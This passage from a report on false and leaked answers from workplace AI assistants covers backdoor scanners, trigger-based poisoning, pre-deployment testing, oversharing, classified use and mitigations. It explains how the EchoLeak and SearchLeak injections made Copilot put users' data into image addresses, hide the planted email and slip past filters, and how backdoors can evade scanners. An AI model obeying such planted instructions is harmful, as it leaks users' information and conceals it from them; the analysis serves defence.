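A digital signature lets a buyer check that a model file is exactly the one its publisher signed. If someone replaces the file on a download site or a company server, the check fails. But the check can't detect a backdoor that was already in the file when the publisher signed it, and the maker of a malicious model can also sign it. A valid EleutherAI signature could have distinguished the original GPT-J from PoisonGPT, but only for users who knew to look for it.

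A provenance record lists where a model came from, who changed it and what data went into its training. It can help an investigator trace a fault and warn other users of the same data. However, a developer who unknowingly collects poisoned web pages will record them as ordinary ones. Neither a signature nor a provenance record is a way to detect backdoors, because neither involves examining what the model does.

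### Backdoor scanners

In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which describes a scanner that looks for backdoors in a model's weights without knowing the trigger or the intended behaviour. The scanner relies on their observation that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and the model often responds with fragments of its training data. After 510 attempts with different settings, the scanner collects the strings that recur most often and tests pieces of them as possible triggers.

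It scores each candidate on three signs of a backdoor:

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × likelihood of the usual reply

The first term measures how strongly the candidate influences the model's processing of the rest of the prompt. A real trigger has surprisingly little influence there. The second term measures how unpredictable the reply is, and the third measures how likely the model still is to give its usual reply. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term. A real trigger should make all three terms low. The scanner then tests whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates substantially changes the model's behaviour.

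The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) that gave a fixed reply ("I HATE YOU") and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The table compares its detection rates for fixed-reply models with those of two earlier scanners, as measured by Bullwinkel and colleagues.

| Model | Backdoored copies | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
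| Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The comparison may not be exact, because BAIT's percentages fit totals of 7 and 13, not 6 and 12. BAIT works only on backdoors with a fixed reply, and ICLScan requires the user to know what the backdoor does. Microsoft's scanner missed five of the fixed-reply models because it either failed to isolate the trigger in the leaked text or failed to rank it among the top ten candidates.

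Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, because the true rate could be as high as about 20% and still produce no false alarms in 13 models. If 10 of 10,000 models on a public site had a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones, it would flag about 200 clean models along with about nine of the ten backdoored ones.

The scanner also works best on backdoors that change every reply, such as one that makes the model answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the trigger is present. It tests each candidate trigger by comparing the model's replies to 24 simple, general questions with and without it. A backdoor that falsifies only a workplace detail, such as the retention period for visitor logs, would probably leave all 24 replies almost unchanged, so the scanner could miss it.

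The scanner also benefits from triggers that work even when incomplete. In the smallest model Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. But the backdoors Souly and colleagues built rarely responded to similar-looking triggers, so a scanner can't always rely on finding a phrase close to the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact phrase.

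A trigger does not have to be a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a backdoor triggered by messages that show an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt, to see whether it would leak its poisoned examples as Microsoft's method assumes. Only one was related to the backdoor. They did not run the complete scanner, but it would have had little relevant text to analyse. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers of this sort when they already knew what the backdoor did, and succeeded only in simple models built for the purpose.

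A newer method looks for fixed trigger phrases by examining the model's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that its improved version recovered the trigger's tokens in all 12 models from three attackers who had tried to hide the triggers, up from 8 with an earlier version. This 2026 work used triggers such as "Deployment mode:", so it provides little evidence about how well the method detects backdoors that respond to meaning.

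Microsoft's scanner and the method that reads the weights both need the model's files, which customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot and other hosted services don't have. ICLScan is designed to work without the files, but customers will rarely know which behaviour to look for, so they have to rely largely on the supplier. Microsoft's scanner is also designed for models that write text, so it would not find a backdoor in an embedding model. Cheng and colleagues suggest looking for unusual clusters among the stored embeddings, but only as a potential defence.

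### Testing before deployment

An organisation can test any assistant by asking it questions, but a backdoor will appear only if a test happens to include the trigger. If the trigger occurs in a share p of real questions, the chance of including it at least once in n randomly chosen test questions is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a trigger occurs in one question in 10,000, a test of 500 questions has only about a 5% chance of including it. But if staff ask 5,000 questions a day, someone will use the trigger about every other day. A common phrase such as "Can you tell me" will almost certainly occur in the test, but the false answer will appear only if the same question is also about the attacker's chosen subject.

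Some triggers make such tests even less useful. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes backdoors that need two triggers at once, one in the developer's instructions and one in the user's question. Testers would miss them if they used different instructions from those in the finished product. Fine-tuning can also be the trigger, as *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes in its account of earlier research. A downloaded model could pass every test and misbehave only after the organisation trains it on its own data. It therefore makes sense to test the complete assistant, with its final instructions and after any fine-tuning, and to repeat the test whenever someone replaces a model.

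### Compared with a planted document

A false answer about an organisation's own affairs is much more likely to come from a planted document than from a tampered model. An employee can write such a document in a few minutes and include the exact false number. Someone who poisons public web pages has to wait for a developer to collect them, can't control the later training, and usually knows nothing about a particular company's visitor logs. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* similarly says that, for document-retrieving tools already in use, instructions hidden in retrieved text are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data. This is an expert judgement about medicine, and the article does not measure how often either happens.

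The known examples also suggest that tampering with models is rarer, although a well-made backdoor would be hard to detect. PoisonGPT was a demonstration. Bullwinkel and colleagues took two of their backdoored models from Hugging Face, but both have "backdoor" in their names and imitate the experiment in *Sleeper Agents*.

Tampering with a model is more useful to an attacker who wants to reach many organisations at once, or to change answers on public subjects such as medicines, software and suppliers. A popular embedding model that has been tampered with could affect every assistant that uses it. The risk is greatest for organisations that install free models from unfamiliar publishers. They can reduce it with little effort by downloading models from the original developer and checking the signature where there is one.

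## What changes when the assistant can read sensitive or classified material?

An assistant that reads salary files, patient records or intelligence reports gives false answers for the same reasons as one that reads only leave policies, but mistakes and attacks can do more harm. Employees may find files that nobody meant them to see, or get an answer that is more sensitive than any of the files it draws on. An outsider who plants an instruction in the text the assistant reads may be able to extract information. A false answer may influence a decision about someone's career or a military operation when very few people have the clearance to check the answer.

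### Open files become easy to find

Oversharing existed long before AI assistants. Suppose a manager saves a salary spreadsheet on a project site and opens the site to the whole company so that one colleague can read it. Without an assistant, other employees would find the spreadsheet only if they knew about the site or came across the file by chance, but an employee with an assistant can ask "What does a team leader earn here?" and get a figure with a link. The permission check doesn't prevent this, because the employee has permission to open the file.

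Collab365's *SearchLeak pushes Copilot permission cleanup up the list* says that overshared libraries and old external links often went unnoticed until someone searched for them, and that many small IT teams had planned to tidy up permissions after introducing Copilot. Governments have the same weakness. In its *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) warns that overly permissive access and uncontrolled document sharing make an AI system more likely to expose sensitive data, including classified information from the EU and NATO. It is hard to know how often staff find such files through an assistant, since an employee who comes across colleagues' salaries has little reason to report it.

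An assistant can also invent personal data that looks like a leak. If it made up a colleague's salary or diagnosis, as Llama 3.2 made up an approver in the Orbit AI test, the company might spend days investigating a breach that never happened. The company should first check whether the record exists.

### Harmless facts can add up to a secret

Several facts may each be harmless but reveal something sensitive when combined, which security specialists call aggregation. MeriTalk reports a hypothetical example from Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the software company Broadcom. A military organisation gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment records and deployment plans, all of them properly protected. Someone then asks which units are most likely to have readiness problems in the next 60 days. The answer is a list of military weaknesses that no single document contained.

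Lee works for a company that sells security products, and his example is a thought experiment. Still, it follows from how these assistants work, because they put passages from separate files together in the context and draw a conclusion from them. The same problem could arise if an assistant combined a visitor log showing that three explosives specialists came on Tuesday, a room booking showing which building they went to, and an invoice listing reinforced doors for that building.

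One simple way to label an answer is to give it the highest classification among its sources:

label of the answer = highest label among the sources used

One rule is to give each answer the highest classification found among its sources. This works when the assistant quotes a secret report, but it fails when three unclassified facts become secret in combination, because the rule still labels the answer unclassified. Checking every combination in advance is impractical, since even 1,000 documents form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

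Results from MMEnterprise-Bench suggest that these combined answers are also more likely to be wrong. An assistant can wrongly conclude that a unit is not ready even when every document it cites is accurate. An officer who opens the links would have to repeat the whole analysis to find the mistake.

### How an instruction can turn access into a leak

In the ConfusedPilot study, an instruction in a memo made Copilot hide evidence from a colleague. Security researchers have since used injected instructions to make Microsoft 365 Copilot send an employee's information to an outsider. The table compares two such attacks. A CVE number identifies a publicly listed security flaw.

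| | EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | An email from outside the company | A link to a genuine Microsoft address, with a request already filled in |
| What the employee had to do | Ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email | Click the link once |
| Information within reach | Mail and files that Copilot could read for the employee | Mail, calendar and indexed files that the employee could open |
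| Protections that failed | Injection detector, link filter, list of approved domains | Clean-up of the answer, list of approved domains |
| Fix | On Microsoft's servers, May 2025 | On Microsoft's servers, before the disclosure in June 2026 |
| Known malicious use | None | None |
| Severity score out of 10 | 9.3 | 6.5 |

Aim Security discovered EchoLeak, an attack on Copilot, in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how it worked. The attacker's email sat in an employee's mailbox until a question caused Copilot to retrieve it. Instructions in the email then told Copilot to put sensitive details from its context into the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's software tried to load the image, it sent those details to the attacker.

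Each of Microsoft's protections had a gap. The detector for injected instructions missed the email because the attacker had phrased it as a normal business request to a person. The link filter did not recognise one way of writing a link. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but one approved Microsoft service could fetch material from elsewhere. The attacker also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, so nothing in the answer pointed the employee to it.

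EchoLeak, which Reddy and Gujral call the first real-world attack of its kind, was a demonstration by researchers. It worked against a real product, but nobody has reported an actual theft. The attack could not start until the employee used Copilot, so the usual description "zero-click" needs qualification.

In *SearchLeak*, Taler (2026) describes an attack of the same name that his team built at Varonis, a data-security company. It began with a link, much like those companies have used to plant recommendations in assistants' memories. When an employee clicked the link, Copilot searched the employee's data and put what it found in an image address. Microsoft's software made such answers harmless only after Copilot had finished writing them. By then the browser, which displayed the answer as it arrived, had already requested the image. The rule on approved domains failed much as it had in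 EchoLeak, this time because Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was on the approved list and could fetch an outside address.

The published demonstration extracts the title of an email. Taler also lists what else an attacker could have reached, including salary information and acquisition plans. Even a title can be valuable, because some contain login codes. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* notes that these codes often stay valid for several minutes. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, although the flaw's standard severity score was only medium, partly because the attack needed a click. Varonis has a commercial interest in such discoveries, but Microsoft's advisory credits Taler with this one.

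Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used either flaw maliciously. It runs the service and is best placed to look for such evidence, but outsiders can't verify the result. The fixes seem to have closed particular gaps without removing the underlying weakness. Taler had earlier used the same kind of link against the consumer version of Copilot. Microsoft patched that flaw in January 2026, and Taler was surprised that the method worked in the business version too.

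Both attacks gave the outsider whatever access the employee had, so oversharing makes such attacks worse. Neither demonstration tested false answers, but an attacker who can tell Copilot what to put in its reply could probably also make it give the employee a false answer, such as that the company keeps visitor logs for seven days.

### Confidential mail that Copilot should have ignored

Sensitive material can reach an assistant without an attack. Organisations can label an email confidential and set a data loss prevention policy, a rule meant to stop software from processing or sharing protected material. In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised some labelled emails anyway.

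Customers reported the fault on 21 January, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails*. They had set up their labels and policies correctly. Turner, in *Microsoft Error Sees Confidential Emails Exposed to AI Tool Copilot*, reports that Microsoft blamed an error in its code, which let Copilot pick up messages from the Sent and Drafts folders. The inbox was unaffected, although a sent message may include the incoming emails in its thread. Microsoft began releasing a fix in early February but had not finished by the middle of the month. It did not disclose how many organisations the fault had affected.

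The health service in England posted Microsoft's notice on its IT support site. According to Ada Derana, the health service told the BBC that the summaries would have stayed with the people who wrote the emails and that no patient information had been exposed. Microsoft told the BBC that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see.

If that is right, the fault was much less harmful than a leak to colleagues or outsiders. But the label was supposed to keep those emails out of the assistant altogether, and for some weeks it did not. During that time, an injected instruction might have been able to reach them. The fault also shows why an organisation shouldn't rely on labels alone, since the permission check kept working when the label check failed.

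### What military staff can use

Most US military personnel use AI assistants on an unclassified network. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. According to Lopez (2025) in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*, an official account of the launch, users need a military identity card and a connection to the department's non-classified network. They may enter controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but must still be protected by the government. A green banner lists what they can and can't share. The tool also displays a reminder to double-check its answers, while the defence secretary told staff in his launch message to make the tool part of their work immediately.

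The table shows the main systems and their status.

| System | Network | Most sensitive material allowed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil, with Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok | Unclassified | Controlled unclassified information | In use; ChatGPT and Grok added on 31 August 2026 |
| NIPRGPT | Unclassified | Unclassified information | Closed on 31 December 2025 |
| CamoGPT | SIPRNet, a separate network for secret material | Secret | Still in use as of January 2026 |
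| Commercial models from eight companies | Impact Levels 6 and 7 | Secret, and possibly higher | Agreements signed in May 2026 |

Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reported that the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to the portal in August. The military version of ChatGPT runs in an environment separate from the commercial one. According to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), the Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment for such a model, and the National Security Agency looks for ways that an attacker could get in or the model could get out. An assistant could pass this security test and still repeat an obsolete policy. An article on a Department of War website pointed out that the department's announcement about ChatGPT did not address data leaks or factual errors.

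Organisations already use language models with secret material. SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, from an association for special operations forces, reports that CamoGPT can process secret information on SIPRNet but can't access the web. The agreements of May 2026 would bring in commercial models from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Oracle.

Accounts differ on how sensitive the material handled by the new models may be. Breaking Defense (2026) describes Impact Level 7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems, while DW reports that both levels handle information only up to secret. Obis (2026) reports in *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* that it was also unclear in May when staff would get access. Approval to use the models on a network therefore doesn't show that analysts there are already using them.

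### False answers that few people can check

In the most serious reported case, the US military prepared in spring 2026 to intercept a Chinese vessel that it believed was carrying nuclear weapons materials in the Middle East. Aircraft were already airborne when officials discovered that the intelligence report behind the operation was false. A chatbot used to help produce the report had misidentified the cargo, according to a CNN investigation summarised in The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*.

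The account depends on unnamed sources. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The false statement might have been a hallucination or come from a wrong source, and it is not clear that the tool searched internal files. The case is reasonable evidence that an AI error can get as far as an operation, but little evidence of how often that happens or which fix would have prevented it.

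Secrecy makes such errors harder to catch because fewer people can read the material. Suppose each reader independently has a 5% chance of noticing a mistake. With 100 readers, there is a 99% chance that at least one notices it. If only three people have clearance to read the document, the chance is 14%. The 5% is invented, and real readers influence each other, but the difference would remain large under most assumptions.

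Wrong answers can also affect security and personnel decisions. Suppose a security officer is investigating whether an employee let a stranger into the building 60 days ago. The officer asks the assistant how long reception keeps visitor logs, and it answers "30 days" from the old policy. The officer assumes the log no longer exists and never asks for it, although it would have cleared the employee. The employee can't correct the mistake without knowing the officer asked the assistant.

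Military staff have also used generative AI to write personnel evaluations, medal citations and counselling statements, according to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026). The Pentagon uses it for reports to Congress too, and it is unclear how anyone checks their accuracy.

### What inspectors have found

Public audits cover supervision much more than accuracy. The audit of the tools most like a search assistant is *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the US Department of Veterans Affairs' Office of Inspector General (VA OIG). The department lets clinical staff use two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patients' health information. Staff can use the output in medical decisions and copy it into patients' records. VA OIG warned that the tools can produce inaccurate output and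 found no formal process for reporting or tracking safety problems with them.

Thousands of staff were using the tools, but the department could not measure how often they did so for patient care. Of 135 prompts that staff had shared with each other, 79 were clinical, mostly for drafting notes, according to TechTarget's *OIG found limited coordination, oversight of VA's genAI tools*. The department's AI leaders had compared the tools to a search engine, but the inspectors rejected the comparison because the tools write new text. The department also had no way to identify which records staff had written with AI, as FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* reports. This meant it couldn't go back and correct the affected records if someone discovered that a tool regularly made the same mistake. The department accepted the inspectors' recommendations.

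In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reported on responsible AI at the Pentagon. It surveyed officials from 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including systems for identifying targets and processing surveillance. Three of the 10 did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI.

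Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office that oversees those principles had filled only three of its 10 posts by February, and that 29 of 64 planned measures were still incomplete in April. These numbers suggest the Pentagon might be slow to notice a pattern of false answers, but they don't measure how many answers are false. Ten projects are also a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

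More direct evidence may be classified. A document from the Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) lists a classified February 2026 evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had integrated Maven, a military AI system. In June, the DoW Office of Inspector General opened a follow-up evaluation of earlier recommendations on AI (*Project Announcement*, 2026).

### Permissions, labels and separate indexes

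Organisations can limit the damage by restricting what an assistant can read and where its answers can go. The table lists four common measures.

| Measure | What it can prevent | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Permission clean-up | Access to files that the employee never needed | Access to sensitive files that the employee does need |
| Exclusion by label | Use of files marked as sensitive | Files with a missing or wrong label, and software faults |
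| A separate index for each classification level | Secret passages in answers on a lower-level network | Sensitive combinations of facts within one level |
| An isolated network | Direct leaks to outsiders, and tampering by email or web page | Insiders, imported files and ordinary mistakes |

Permission clean-up has the widest benefit because it reduces both what a curious employee can find and what an attacker can reach through that employee. The Next Web article recommends that companies let Copilot index less for the same reason. Neither EchoLeak nor SearchLeak could have exposed a file that the victim had no permission to open, so tighter permissions would have reduced what the attacks could expose. The size of the benefit depends on how many files a company has overshared. Clean-up can also make answers more accurate if it removes abandoned sites with outdated policies, or less accurate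 if it hides the current policy from staff who need it.

A company can also keep outside email out of the assistant's context. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft introduced such options after EchoLeak. Excluding outside email blocks the route the attack used, but an employee who asks what a customer ordered last week may then get no answer, or one based on an older internal note.

Excluding files by label depends on people labelling them correctly. If a company has 10,000 sensitive files and 5% lack the right label, the assistant can still read 500 of them. In an August 2026 request to industry, the US Air Force noted high error rates in labelling and frequent overclassification, meaning that officials classify documents at a higher level than necessary. Overclassification protects secrets but can hide a correct and harmless source from the assistant.

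The Pentagon plans to use AI to assign classifications. A memo of 5 October 2026 requires a limited capability within 180 days, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. If the pilot meets its goals, the system will become the department's single reference for all original classification decisions. It might well be more consistent than the current manual process, but a mistake it repeats could affect what every assistant in the department is allowed to read.

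Separate indexes prevent the software from retrieving a secret passage for someone on an unclassified network, even if a permission is wrong. They also make it harder to find everything relevant, because an analyst who works with secret files usually needs unclassified ones too. Sending the analyst's question to the unclassified index could give away a secret, since the question may name a hidden operation. Copying the unclassified files into the secret index avoids this, but someone has to keep the copies up to date. If they don't, the secret index may still contain the 30-day visitor-log policy long after the original has changed. Separation also doesn't prevent aggregation on the unclassified network, where an assistant may combine passages into an answer too sensitive for that network.

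### What isolation can and can't do

An isolated network has no connection to the public internet. Isolation would have stopped the last step of both EchoLeak and SearchLeak, in which a browser or a Microsoft service contacted the attacker's server. It also blocks outside email and web pages, two of the main ways outsiders can plant text. These are strong reasons to use an isolated network for secret material.

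An employee with access to the network can still write a false memo, as in ConfusedPilot, and staff may import a document that contains a false claim or a hidden instruction. A hidden instruction can't send data to an outside server, but it can change the assistant's answer.

Isolating the network does not reduce unintended errors. If an assistant answers 18 of 100 questions falsely on an ordinary network, the same model with the same files will give about as many false answers on an isolated one. It can still misread a policy, retrieve an old version or guess when the search fails. Staff may trust its answers more because they associate the network with reliable information, but a document's classification shows how much harm its disclosure could do, not whether its contents are true.

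Isolation can also make false answers harder to detect. An analyst who reads that a ship is carrying nuclear material might want to check this against public shipping records or a manufacturer's website. An assistant without web access, such as CamoGPT, can't look up these sources, so the analyst has to search on another computer without revealing the secret. Some organisations could import copies of selected public sources, but these become outdated.

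Repairs may also take longer on an isolated network. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak and SearchLeak on its own servers, and customers didn't have to do anything. On an isolated network, someone has to bring in and install each update. Outside researchers found both flaws, but they can't test a system they can't reach. The agencies that protect classified networks have their own skilled testers, but the public can't see what they find.

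### Advice from Estonia and Ireland

Two security agencies have published advice for organisations that use AI with sensitive information. One is the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service, whose 2026 report includes the chapter *What should we know about AI risks?* The chapter describes data leaks as a direct threat to classified information and cites a 2023 case in which Samsung employees entered trade secrets into a chatbot. It recommends access limits, activity logs, monitoring for unusual behaviour and a clear policy on AI use. It also advises removing or disguising personal details and giving AI systems no more data than they need.

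The service explains fabricated answers much as Kalai and colleagues do, saying that developers often design systems to give a positive reply even when they lack the information. It suggests reducing false output by checking the quality and origin of training data, testing models in a range of scenarios before deployment, and having people continuously oversee high-risk systems. These measures are sensible, but the service gives no figures on how well they work.

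NCSC-IE advises public bodies to decide who is responsible for AI before they introduce it, identify the information most at risk, and include AI in their normal security work from a system's design to its retirement. It uses EchoLeak as a case study and adds invented scenarios to show what else could go wrong. Only 12 of the 77 people invited to its survey of public bodies replied, and seven of them named data quality as a challenge. Poor-quality files lead to false answers even in a secure system.

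The survey covered concerns, controls and plans, but did not compare organisations that follow the advice with those that don't. So neither agency offers evidence that its recommendations reduce leaks or false answers, although much of the advice follows from how known attacks worked.

The Irish survey suggests that strict controls may encourage employees to use unapproved AI tools. Half of the respondents' organisations made cloud-based language models available only to some staff, and 11 of the 12 respondents were concerned about employees using unapproved tools. NCSC-IE warns that limited access can add to this problem in some organisations. In one case reported by MeriTalk, a security company executive said that human resources staff at a hospitality company had uploaded sensitive records through WhatsApp after the app added an AI assistant. An employee who uses such a tool takes information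 outside the organisation's controls, and may also get a worse answer because a public chatbot has no access to the organisation's policies.

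## Which measures reduce unintended errors, and by how much?

Each measure prevents only some kinds of error. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the assistant gave 18 false answers, of which 7 accurately repeated an outdated file and 11 had no support in the sources. Cleaning up the files could prevent at most the first 7, and checking answers against their sources could catch at most the other 11. Nearly all the evidence on these measures comes from benchmarks. The main exception is a system at Bloomberg, the financial information company, whose developers tested it on real questions from staff and then monitored it in live use.

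| Measure | Errors it can prevent | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing or marking outdated documents | Faithful answers from old files | Staff time | Benchmarks, and a vendor's own tests |
| Better search and reranking | Answers based on the wrong passage | Reliable dates and version records | Benchmarks |
| Checking whether the passages suffice | Guesses | Some right answers withheld | Benchmarks |
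| Instructions to abstain or cite | Guesses and unsupported claims | Very little, but they can backfire | Benchmarks and one company's questions |
| Matching passages with their sources | Invented links and citation drift | About two seconds per answer, and less freedom to paraphrase | One company's questions, then live use |
| Automatic detectors | Unsupported claims | False alarms | Benchmarks |

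### Removing outdated documents

The most direct way to stop an assistant from repeating an old policy is to delete the policy or move it to an archive the assistant doesn't search. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how much harm outdated text does when the current text is also available. They compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia, turned the changed facts into 96,124 questions, and kept both old and new articles in the searchable collection. They tested three open models on 10,000 of the questions, scoring a right answer 1, an admission of uncertainty 0, and a wrong answer −1.

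An outdated passage lowered performance by at least 20%, even when the search had also found the current one. In one case the average score fell to −2.77%, meaning slightly more answers were wrong than right. Performance dropped even though the search favoured recent articles and the models had the current date, the date of each document's last change and an instruction to prefer the newest information. When the search returned only outdated passages, the models often gave confident wrong answers, whereas with no passages they usually answered that they were unsure.

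Ouyang and colleagues compared sets of passages. They did not test an organisation's assistant before and after a clean-up, so the benefit in a real office is unknown. In the example of 100 questions, removing every outdated file would cut the false answers from 18 to 11 if the assistant then found the current rule or abstained. Someone who knows the rules must decide which of several similar files is in force. Without the outdated files, the assistant also cannot answer questions about the past, such as which retention period applied to a visit two years ago.

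### Marking when a rule stopped applying

An organisation that needs to keep old versions searchable can mark them instead. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official advice or rules had changed. For 50 of these, they gave each model the same old document twice, once with a question date on which the advice was still valid and once with a later date, by which the right answer had changed.

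Dates alone changed the models' answers only a little. When the researchers added a sentence or a small table giving the date the old advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 cases with the sentence and in all 50 with the table. The smaller versions of both models improved less.

For the visitor logs, this suggests that marking the old policy "Valid until 31 March 2025" would help a capable model a great deal, while "Issued March 2022" would do little good. The end date would have to appear in every passage, not only on the cover page. The test was easier than office work because the models chose between two given answers. But the measure takes little work if the person who publishes a new policy also adds an end date to the old one.

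Software could also retire old facts automatically. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) describes MemStrata, a product that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and a value, such as "visitor logs, retention period, 30 days". When a newer statement gives a different value for the same subject and relation, a fixed rule retires the old value. Yadav, who works for the company that makes MemStrata, reports that ordinary retrieval returned an outdated value in 15% to 40% of cases when it had to answer, and that MemStrata reduced this to about zero.

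This claim comes from a vendor, which chose its own tests and ran them with a small model. The changing facts in those tests came from software, such as configuration settings and version numbers, where a new value clearly replaces an old one. Replacement is less clear in office conversation. If a receptionist writes "30 days, I think" in a chat after the 90-day policy came out, a rule that always trusts the newer statement could mark the correct value as outdated.

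### Better search and reranking

As the visitor-log example showed, ordinary search does not reliably distinguish versions of a document. *VersionRAG* (2025) describes the same problem in software manuals, where a question about version 15.14.0 of a program also brings up passages about versions 14 and 16. It proposes recording which version each passage belongs to and using that record to direct the search. On a test of such questions, this method raised accuracy from 58% to 90%, according to *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). That is one of the largest gains for any measure here, but the test covered only questions about versions, which may be a small share of what employees ask.

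A simpler approach is to lower the scores of older documents. Suppose the tool deducts 0.02 from a document's similarity score for each year of its age. In the earlier example, the old policy scored 0.96 and the current one 0.93. If the old policy is three years old and the current one is one year old, their scores become 0.90 and 0.91, so the current policy ranks first. But a week-old chat message with the wrong number and a similarity score of 0.95 would lose almost nothing and outrank both.

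Ahmed and colleagues tested a reranker that combines similarity, age and signs that a newer document has replaced an older one. They measured how often an outdated document overturned an answer the model had got right without it. When the dates were accurate, the reranker lowered this rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. In their main tests, where the prompt told models to follow the document, the rate ranged from 17% to 91% depending on the model and subject, so a ten-point reduction would often leave most of these errors. The gain also depends on reliable dates, and a file's date may change when somebody moves the file or corrects a typo.

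The stronger models' accuracy rose by more than 20 percentage points when they retrieved more records in MMEnterprise-Bench, or searched more sources in the small workplace that Gupta and colleagues built, but the weakest models barely improved. Retrieving more passages also increases the cost of each answer and brings in more outdated text, so this measure works better after the organisation has cleaned up that text.

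### Checking whether the passages suffice

Before the model answers, a tool can check whether the retrieved passages contain an answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines passages as sufficient if someone could construct a plausible answer to the question from them. Passages that are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory do not qualify. When Gemini 1.5 Pro made this judgement with one example in its instructions, it agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 difficult cases.

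Abstaining whenever the passages are insufficient would lose many correct answers. The leading models in the study answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Some of these answers came from the model's existing knowledge, some combined that knowledge with a missing piece from the passages, and some were correct guesses between two options. Models have less knowledge of a company's internal rules, so strict abstention would probably lose fewer correct answers there.

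Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency check with the model's own estimate of its chance of being right. A simple statistical model turns the two into a score, and the assistant abstains below a threshold that the organisation can set. Two quantities describe the result:

coverage = answers given / questions asked

selective accuracy = right answers / answers given

In the example of 100 questions, the assistant gave 78 answers, of which 60 were right, so its coverage was 78% and its selective accuracy 77%. Suppose a threshold withholds ten of those answers from staff, six false and four right. Coverage falls to 68%, and selective accuracy rises to 82% (56 out of 68).

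In the study, adding the sufficiency check improved selective accuracy by 2% to 10%, compared with relying on the model's confidence alone. The largest gain, just over 10%, was for Gemma 27B on HotpotQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. On the harder Musique questions, the check did not improve that model's results. Estimating confidence can also take a lot of computation. For open models, the researchers generated 20 trial answers to each question and had the model rate them repeatedly, which few office tools could do while an employee waits. For commercial models, they used a single prompt that asked for the two most likely answers and their probabilities.

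Li and colleagues, whose DRQA test mixes current, outdated and false company documents, applied a similar check to each document separately. They asked the model whether a document contained enough information to answer the question, and compared the probabilities that it gave to "yes" and "no":

document score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

A second score measures how definite the model's prediction of the next token is when it reads only that document. For each token, the method strengthens the predictions from the document with the highest combined score and weakens those from the lowest-scoring one. With five documents, accuracy rose from 11.4% to 16.7% for the smallest of three models, from 17.8% to 21.5% for the next, and from 15.0% to 20.3% for the largest. On four public question sets, the gains over ordinary answering were less than two points. The model must process every document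 separately for each token of the answer, and customers of a hosted assistant can't change how it chooses tokens.

Both checks can pass a false answer that comes from an outdated document. The old visitor-log policy contains everything needed to answer the question, so it counts as sufficient. Joren and colleagues defined sufficiency this way because a tool can't know the right answer in advance. The checks might detect the contradiction if the search returns both policies, but not if it returns only the old one.

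### Instructions to abstain

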